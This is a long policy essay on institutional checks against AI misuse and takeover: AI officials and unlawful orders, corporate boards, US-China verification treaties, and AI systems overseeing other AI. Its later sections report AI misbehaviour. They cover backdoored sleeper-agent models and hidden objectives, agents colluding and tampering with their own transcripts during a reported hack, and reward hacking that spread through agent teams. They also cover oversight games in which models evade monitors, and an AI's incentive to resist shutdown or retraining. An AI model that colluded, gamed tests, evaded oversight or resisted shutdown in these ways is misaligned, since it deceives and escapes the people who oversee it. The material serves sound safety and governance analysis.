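| Three judges chosen at random | It depends on the majority | A ruling takes time |

American presidents have the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, which they usually exercise through the Justice Department. But an AI that always accepted the president's interpretation would in effect be loyal to one leader. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI officials to refuse an order that the president has declared lawful.

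Predicting a court's ruling would tie the AI to a human authority outside the executive. The AI would have to ignore improper influences, such as the chance that someone bribes the judge, hides the evidence or obtains a pardon. Otherwise it would be estimating whether the official could get away with the order, rather than whether the order was legal.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these systems should first go to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Random selection matters more than the number of judges. If one judge in five would wrongly approve a given order, a randomly chosen judge would approve it 20% of the time, and a majority of three randomly chosen judges would approve it about 10% of the time. An official who could choose the judge would almost always find one who would approve it.

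Until the panel rules, the AI should probably do whatever a later ruling can most easily undo. Here that means continuing to pay and reporting the dispute to the court and to Congress. If the official turned out to be right, the agency could recover some of the money, but a late payment would not help someone who had already lost their home. The AI should do no more than decline and report. If it locked the official out of the agency's computers, it would be taking power for itself.

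This procedure suits decisions that can wait a few days. If a commander orders an AI system to fire on an approaching boat, there is no time for a panel. The system would have to rely on its own reading of the law or hand the decision to another human.

### Published rules and hidden loyalties

Some developers publish the rules they write for how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that seizing power has traditionally required, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. Publishing the rules lets outsiders object to them and notice when a model breaks them. But the constitution covers Anthropic's mainline models and not every specialised one, so a model built for an army could follow different rules.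 Davidson and colleagues also want developers to write a ban on helping with coups into their government contracts.

Published rules do little to stop someone who secretly trains a model to break them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An insider could give a model a hidden loyalty in a similar way, using a trigger that no tester would think to try.

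Auditors are more likely to find a model's hidden objective if they can examine its weights and training data. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. This is encouraging, though the teams knew they were looking for something, and the researchers had not tried as hard to hide the objective as a real conspirator would.

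Rules on AI could pay more attention to training. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey which found that AI governance concentrates on deployment and later monitoring, when the important design choices have already had their effects. A hidden loyalty is a clear example of such a choice, because someone would have to add it during development.

At that stage, the safeguard is to share authority within the company. No one person, including the chief executive, should be able to change a frontier model's training data or instructions, or use a version without its usual safeguards. Two people from separate teams would have to approve each of these actions, a rule similar to the one militaries use for nuclear weapons. A permanent log would go to someone neither of them manages.

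A much smaller incident shows why the approval has to be hard to bypass. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company said someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation, bypassing its review process. It published the instructions and promised stricter checks. Users noticed within hours because the change was so crude, but they would have had little chance of noticing a loyalty that affected only a few important decisions.

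Shared authority also becomes less reliable as companies automate. If one engineer uses AI to write a change and another uses the same AI to review it, two people have approved the change but neither may have understood it. At least one reviewer needs the time and skill to check the work personally, even if that slows research.

### Access for legislatures, courts and citizens

A group with exclusive access to the best AI would not need to corrupt anyone else's systems. It could use the AI to persuade key decision-makers, as Chan and colleagues mention. It could also do far more work than the institutions meant to watch it. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's computers could supply the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. By comparison, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had about 3,500 staff in 2024.

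Fisher argues that better laws alone could not control an executive branch that runs on superintelligence, and that legislatures and courts need AI to help them oversee it, with humans still in charge. A legislature would need models about as capable as the executive's, and its own supply of compute so that the executive could not switch the models off. It would also need a legal right to the records of what government AI agents had done, because its models would have nothing to examine without them.

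Some measures that reduce other risks make access more exclusive. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models, for example, protects the public from criminals who would misuse them, but it leaves the company with AI that nobody outside can use. The executive order of June 2026 encourages early access to new models, which would probably go to executive agencies, so Congress and the courts could be among the last to see what a new model can do.

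Vetted staff in legislatures, courts and audit offices could get access before the general public, which would narrow this gap at little risk. A few hundred such users would be much easier to monitor than millions of customers. Journalists and citizens' groups, who are often the first to discover abuses, would still have to wait. Developers could at least tell the public what their unreleased models can do.

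### Company boards as a check

A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, so in principle a board can prevent one person from controlling the company's AI. OpenAI's board used this power on 17 November 2023 to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. OpenAI was then a business controlled by a nonprofit, whose directors had no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many had a lot of money at stake, because employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

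The directors had the legal authority to act as they did, but the company would have been worth very little without its staff. In this case, refusal by employees defeated a formal check instead of supporting it. Automation would weaken the employees' threat. A board could then dismiss a chief executive without losing the company, but a chief executive whose orders the AI obeyed could also ignore the board. Directors would need a technical way to enforce their decisions, such as a system that stopped the company's internal models from accepting instructions from anyone the board had dismissed.

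OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept considerable power when the company restructured in October 2025. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time, and its safety and security committee can stop a release. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of profit in safety decisions. However, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. The Foundation also held about 26% of the company's shares, which gave it a strong financial interest in OpenAI's growth.

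Anthropic separates money from oversight more clearly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that carry no right to profits, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority.

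The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) noted that the stock listing would make Anthropic the most valuable public benefit corporation. The listing also complicated its ownership. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust has no vote on the directors it does not appoint, and the founders hold a majority of the votes for those seats. Outside investors therefore cannot choose any director without the founders' agreement.

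This protects Anthropic's mission from impatient shareholders but gives less protection from the founders, who can dissolve the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The Trust is more than symbolic, because the founders would need to be unanimous and win outside votes to dissolve it. But it can act only by replacing directors, who would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. During an intelligence explosion, that could take too long unless the directors had agreed beforehand on when to stop a model.

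As far as outsiders know, neither the Foundation nor the Trust has overruled its company's leaders on a question of safety. The events of 2023 suggest that such a body should plan in advance how to keep the company running after a dispute and explain its reasons to employees immediately, neither of which OpenAI's board did.

### Abuse of the power to restrain AI

A government strong enough to restrain AI companies could use the same power to take control of AI itself. Chan and colleagues worry that a government with the power to slow research could hold back every company except one it favours. This concern is especially serious during an intelligence explosion. If the government held all other developers to today's pace while the favoured company moved ten times as fast, that company would be four and a half years of progress ahead, at today's pace, after six months. The government and the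 company could then work together to use AI that no one else had.

The US government can already single out a company without a new AI law. In 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a separate directive led the company to take two models offline without a public explanation of the danger. Neither action proves that officials wanted to help a rival, but a president who did could use the same powers, and outsiders might need months to discover the motive.

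Spreading powerful AI widely would make such favouritism less dangerous but also make misuse easier. If each holder of a dangerous system independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk that year is about 3% with three holders and 63% with a hundred. But additional holders can help to resist a coup. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and that new capabilities could even improve stability in areas where defence has the advantage.

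It therefore makes sense to spread some capabilities more widely than others. AI that audits budgets, analyses laws or finds security flaws in a user's own systems mostly helps people defend themselves, while AI that designs viruses mostly helps attackers. But one general model can often do all of these things, so developers have to rely on filters to block the harmful uses. Anthropic's pause suggests that the filters are not yet good enough.

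The design of the authority that restrains AI developers also affects how easily officials can favour one company. Limits that apply by formula to every large developer, like those in California's SB 27, leave less room for favouritism than licences that officials grant case by case, like those in Khanna's planned bill. A regulator could also publish every exemption and the reasons for it. One body could measure what a model can do, another could order a stop, and a third could hear the appeal, so that an official who wanted to favour one company would need help from people at the other bodies.

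Decisions take longer when authority is divided in this way, and people might have to stop a rogue model quickly. The law could let one official issue emergency orders that expire after a few days unless a court extends them. This would allow a fast response without giving the official lasting control. But the official could issue a new order each time one expired, so the law would also have to forbid renewal without new evidence.

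The most centralised option is a single national project that takes over from the leading companies. It would end the race between them, and a government could slow one project much more easily than several. But it would also put the most capable AI under one chain of command and leave no domestic rival able to expose or resist abuse. Davidson and colleagues advise against such a project unless other risks make it necessary. If a government built one anyway, it would need to decide who could command the AI, and whose orders the AI would refuse, before the project pulled ahead of everyone else.

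## Agreements between rival states

A government that slows its own developers has to consider what rival governments will do in the meantime. The United States and China lead AI development, and each might prefer that both go slowly. But *Pacing the Frontier* notes that countries as well as companies are under pressure not to slow down alone.

### The restraint game

The table gives one state's payoff for each combination of choices.

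| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 8 or 12 | 4 |

The value of racing alone is the uncertain number. A government that thinks it might lose control of the AI it builds would put this value below 10, say at 8, while one that expects lasting dominance might put it at 12.

At 8, neither state wants to break a deal that the other is keeping. Holding back is still risky, because it beats racing only if the rival is more than 67% likely to hold back too. At 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, so a promise alone would not stop either state from racing.

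Verification changes both cases. Suppose it gives a state that holds back some chance of catching a cheating rival in time. If the state catches the rival, it races too, and both end up with 4. The table shows how likely the rival must be to comply for holding back to be as good as racing.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | If racing alone is worth 8 | If racing alone is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
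| 0% | 67% | Never as good |
| 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 17% | 20% |
| 90% | 7% | 7% |

The payoffs are invented, but the pattern is useful. Without verification, a deal depends on both governments believing that even the winner of a race would be in danger, but this belief hardly matters when verification is very good.

How quickly a violation must be detected depends on the size of the lead. A country that is six months ahead can discover a violation after three months and still respond before its rival catches up. The country behind has no such margin, and the leader has more to gain by cheating. A large lead therefore makes an agreement safer for the leader and riskier for the follower. An intelligence explosion would also shorten the time available to respond. At ten times today's pace, a country that cheated could make six months' progress in 18 days, long before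 a quarterly inspection.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack thinks the American lead in research is only a few months and that China could erase it overnight by stealing models or copying algorithms. The lead in chips is much harder to steal. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American developer could therefore match the Chinese pace with part of its compute and spend the rest on safety and security. Even with equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as much of it. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, which Parrack attributes to haste.

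Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when American companies cannot, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling looks like a serious problem if the slowdown is strict, though a looser cap on compute for capabilities research would avoid it. If China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9, and the largest American developer has a quarter of the American total, a 15% cap would leave that developer 0.34 units for capabilities research. A single Chinese project using two-thirds of China's compute would have almost twice as much and, by Parrack's conversion of compute into speed, would work about 40% faster. American developers together would still have more research compute than the Chinese project, but they don't share their results.

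In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence and was "probably many years behind" with its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was defending his government's export control policy, so this is weak evidence that the US advantage in chips will last.

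Keeping a lead also doesn't guarantee enough time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but other countries did not, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

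The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about domestic limits, partly because slower American progress leaves Chinese companies less to copy or steal. The United States could also tighten its limits if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up. But in the project's illustrative example, the strictest risk limits that would keep the United States ahead of China reduce the chance of an AI takeover only from 75% to about 40%. A remaining risk that high would be a good reason to want an international agreement, which the project recommends making as early as possible.

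### What inspectors could check

Most proposals start with compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that frontier AI requires a lot of compute, large clusters are hard to hide, governments can restrict who gets chips, and inspectors can count the chips. Algorithms are easy to hide, and they can't be restricted or counted the way chips can.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) finds that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each method had a 40% chance of catching a violation, all six together would have a 95% chance. If one flaw disabled all three technical methods, the other three would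 still have a 78% chance. According to the table above, a 78% chance would be enough for a state to comply even if it thought its rival would probably cheat.

Engineers have yet to build some of these devices or test them against a determined government. The study covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if countries let inspectors into their data centres. *Article VII*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty, warns that remote monitoring probably has security flaws that would let a chip's owner evade it.

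On-site inspectors could learn trade and military secrets, a problem that also helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Monitoring devices that revealed only whether a computing job was permitted would reduce this risk. Inspectors could also check compute logs like those Dean and Larsen propose for companies.

### Three designs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, describe a draft treaty. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a less restrictive deal called Plan A. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats of sabotage.

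| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states monitor | Chips, training runs and AI researchers | Chips, training runs and the code that data centres run | Rivals' AI projects, by spying |
| What counts as a breach | A training run over the limit, a large unmonitored cluster or banned research | Hidden chips, or a run that differs from its public description | A bid for dominance, especially by handing AI research over to AI |
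| What follows | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Either the US or China can halt the chips | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres |
| What better algorithms would do | Let dangerous training runs fit under the limits | Make the permitted chips far more powerful | Make projects smaller and easier to hide |

### MIRI's treaty

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new frontier ones. The United States and China would lead an executive council to run the agreement and would press other countries to join.

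Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored facilities than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them could reach the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and intelligence services, and would track new ones from the factory.

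These limits would stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run small enough to need no approval could match the capability of a banned one after about four years. This would take two and a half years if training efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, and three months if research were ten times faster than that.

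The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research.

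That plan assumes that people do the research. The treaty was meant to take effect before AI could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do this, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how developers train new ones. AI already does part of Anthropic's research with little supervision, so a government signing the treaty now would probably need those more invasive controls from the start.

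The pause could last decades, until alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a pause does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and adding restrictions in stages.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes, and Plan A would delay it until 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes how several companies in different countries would develop AI slowly under a verified agreement between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

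The blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a scheme in which any data centre that trains AI would have to publish basic information, such as the size of its training runs, and be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed. Software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt them. Halting the chips would be much faster than imposing sanctions, and would work even if the two governments disagreed about whether a breach had occurred. But either government could also shut down AI services that the other's economy depended on, so both would need strong safeguards against accidental or malicious use before they accepted the scheme.

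Plan A lets compute keep growing and tries to slow progress in algorithms. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040* think it should do the opposite, because under the plan a sudden breakthrough would arrive when chips are plentiful. One would restrict chips and let algorithms improve, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another wants to stop researchers from sharing discoveries. A defender of the plan replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Shared secrecy would also be unstable, since the American and Chinese governments could each run a secret discovery in a data centre hidden from the other.

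The critics seem right about chips if a deal might collapse, because every chip built during the deal would be available for the race after a collapse. But a country that bought fewer chips would give up some of AI's benefits while the deal lasted.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that verification cannot settle which country keeps the lead. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Parrack's argument suggests a possible compromise in which the United States shares a research lead it might lose anyway but keeps most of its advantage in chips. China would still have to accept a smaller share of the world's compute, though that share might grow over time.

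### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, have proposed what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try. The sabotage could begin with hackers quietly spoiling a training run, and escalate to attacks on power supplies and finally on data centres. The three want states to make clear in advance what would provoke each response, and to build data centres away from cities.

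Deterrence by threat of attack needs no signed agreement and little trust, because states can already attack one another's data centres. MIRI's proposed treaty ultimately relies on a similar threat, since its members could disrupt a project that ignored sanctions.

The weak point of such agreements is that a breach is hard to recognise. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a company hands research over to AI gradually and in private. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate how much research there had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would see far less. Suppose the service assesses 20 large, harmless projects a year, with a 5% chance of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance. It would have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm that year, and any false alarm could start a war.

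Even successful sabotage might not gain much time. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or what the researchers know. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, a state would have to attack earlier, on weaker evidence, to be sure of stopping it. Deterrence is therefore more useful as a reason to accept inspections than as a replacement for them. A country that feared an attack could invite its rival to check that no bid for dominance was under way.

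### Where diplomacy stands

None of the diplomatic steps taken in 2026 limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

| Step | Who is involved | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, agreed in May | United States and China | Talks on risks and benefits | A promise to meet |
| Incident channel, agreed in September | United States and China | Warnings about serious AI incidents | A political promise with no published trigger |
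| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Testing, incident reports and a possible international institution | A request |
| Understanding on military AI, November | United States and China, by Bessent's account | A human role in major military actions | No published text |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks | A proposal |

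American export controls have legal force, but the United States imposes them without its rivals' agreement. An AI treaty would bind the United States only if two-thirds of the Senate approved it. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but a successor could more easily abandon it.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what happens after a warning. Without these details, one government could mistake an accident for an attack. By comparison, a 1971 agreement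 required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation.

The two governments also describe their November meeting in Shenzhen differently. Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention this agreement. It records Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate on security risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". A November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

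Official Chinese statements about AI have become more alarming. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This makes it harder to argue that Beijing would never consider restraint, but it is little help in predicting what China would let inspectors see.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published in September by the President of the Republic of Finland, comes closest to researchers' proposals. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The published list of signatories includes Germany, Canada and Singapore but not the United States, China or Britain. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute wanted faster action and responded with a statement titled *We must pressure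 AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. The American position is a larger obstacle. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends a more modest approach called "AI safety in parallel". The channel for reporting incidents is probably the best place to make progress for now. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could agree on a short list of incidents to report, such as a model escaping its developer's control or breaking into systems abroad. Reporting these incidents would reveal few secrets, and each government could begin to learn whether the other admits its failures.

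## AI systems as checks on other AI systems

Inspectors, judges and treaty monitors have to read what AI systems produce, and soon there may be far too much of it for people to read. Someone reading eight hours a day at an ordinary pace would get through perhaps 160,000 tokens, so reading the ten trillion that OpenAI can generate daily would take about 60 million people. Much of this output is everyday conversation, but in an intelligence explosion a growing share would be research that few people could follow at any speed. Other AI systems may be the only ones fast and capable enough to read it.

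AI systems could act as checks on other AI systems in three main ways. Rival systems could look for one another's faults. Each generation of models could oversee the next. The law could also let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would lose something by joining a revolt. All three face the objection that an AI overseer may share the flaws or interests of the system it oversees.

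### Rivals that expose one another

The science-fiction writer David Brin thinks AI systems could keep one another honest by pointing out each other's faults, as competing companies, parties and scientists have long done. He calls this reciprocal accountability.

AI systems can check each other only if they are roughly equal in ability. In an intelligence explosion, one developer's newest model could be so far ahead that no rival's model could follow what it was doing. The developer would also have to let a competitor's model read its most secret research. An embedded evaluator could reduce that problem by running the rival's model on a sealed computer inside the company and passing on only that model's findings.

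The rivals might also collude. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that this is easier to prevent than people assume. Developers can use systems with different knowledge and tasks, and can limit what the systems remember and tell one another. Collusion that depends on every system staying silent then becomes fragile, because one report can end it.

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that developers cannot rely on separate tasks to keep agents from communicating. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. Amodei adds that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. All the agents ran on OpenAI's models, so this is not evidence that rivals' models would cooperate.

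### Cheating that spreads without a plot

Agents can also pick up cheating just by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could fail the test or stop and report it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could see their teammates' earlier code. When that code included a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

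Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw those cheats also cheated. The rejected code still showed other agents how to pass the test. Hiding rejected work from the rest of the team would make sense, though Vaid has not tested whether this stops cheating from spreading.

Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 82% cheated despite a warning if the cheat had already passed the check, compared with 20% if the record showed no verdict. An AI system's report of a fault therefore needs to reach the others before anyone approves the work.

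It is unclear how far these results generalise. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most experiments used a single OpenAI model. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But when Vaid gave the networks a different problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

### Responsibility within a team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that adding more reviewers would be enough. The researchers asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

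The share of sepsis cases caught was much lower for a team of one manager and eight coders than for a single agent running on the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, and 36 points with Opus 4.7. But on a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot infer from one task how safely a team will behave on another.

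The team members mostly kept to their own parts of the sepsis program. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. These differences statistically account for 84% of the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 points over an ordinary team, compared with 24 points for a single agent. Some of the improvement probably came from treating more patients at greater expense, since the written requirements seemed to work mainly by making the agents more cautious. The study also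 covers only Claude models, with one model per team. Still, it suggests that a group of AI overseers needs one member with the job of checking the whole system and the power to act.

### Each generation overseeing the next

A developer could also use a model it already trusts to check a slightly more capable one, and then use that second model to check its successor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it, then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability, using the best number of intermediate steps. The points come from the Elo chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead should win ten games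 for every one lost.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping a company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

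In each step, the overseer's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is how far the overseen system is ahead of the overseer in skill at that particular game. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over systems of equal ability.

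| Number of steps | D at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each extra step is another chance to fail. Using four steps works best here, but it still fails two times out of three.

Even with a much higher success rate, oversight would likely fail at some point over many generations. If oversight of each new generation succeeded 95% of the time, the chance that it had never failed would drop below half after 14 generations. That would take seven years at two generations a year, or about eight months if generations arrived ten times as fast. Engels and colleagues suggest estimating this "control half life" as a measure of safety.

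The exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the models tested are now old and the researchers told them to act as a system escaping oversight. The overall pattern is partly encouraging. Greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, but it helped the opponent more in Backdoor Code, the game most like checking research code written by AI.

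The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, in which case one failure could corrupt every overseer that followed.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

The economist Robin Hanson would rely more on shared law than on making AI systems want the right things. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares this to choosing a country to retire in, where people would care whether the residents respected property and kept the peace, but hardly at all how they answered surveys about their values. If AI systems settled disputes with people under the same law that they used among themselves, Hanson expects that people could live comfortably on what they owned, even once their work was worth little. An AI system that helped to seize human property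 would then weaken the law that protected its own, so developers would not need to train it to value the law for itself, as they would with law-following AI.

Hanson's later post *Seek Peace, Not Values* points out that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace among people who differ greatly. A reply on LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argues that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with them. That is surely true, but it doesn't help if nobody can reliably build such an AI. A more damaging objection, from a reader's comment under Hanson's original post, is that fair markets emerged only when somebody stopped the powerful from cheating, and nobody could stop a single dominant AI. Shared law therefore depends on rivals who can enforce it.

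Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model the idea as a game between humans and a misaligned AI powerful enough to have some chance of winning a conflict. A human "attack" includes shutting down or retraining the AI, which its owner may do at any time under current law.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
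| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. A contract not to attack would not solve this, because no court might survive to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small trade, such as vaccine research in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let such AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over harm. A simple right not to be switched off would work less well. People would give something up to honour it and get little in return, so the AI would expect them to break the promise.

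The calculation leaves out the possibility that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein think that if the two sides valued future trades less, they would generally just need more of them. But if there is more than a 1 in 1,667 chance that trade ends before each new exchange, expected gains never reach 5,000, however long the two sides plan to trade. During an intelligence explosion, an AI system that expected its developer to replace it within months would have little reason to wait for distant gains.

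Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could win a conflict at almost no cost. Rights could make matters worse if a weaker system used its wealth to become that powerful. They would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them rights to privacy or to copy themselves. An AI that owns property can also be made to pay when it breaks these rules. They conclude that rights would probably reduce the risk overall, but this conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that conflict is otherwise almost certain. If developers can still control their systems, granting rights early could give up some of that control for little benefit.

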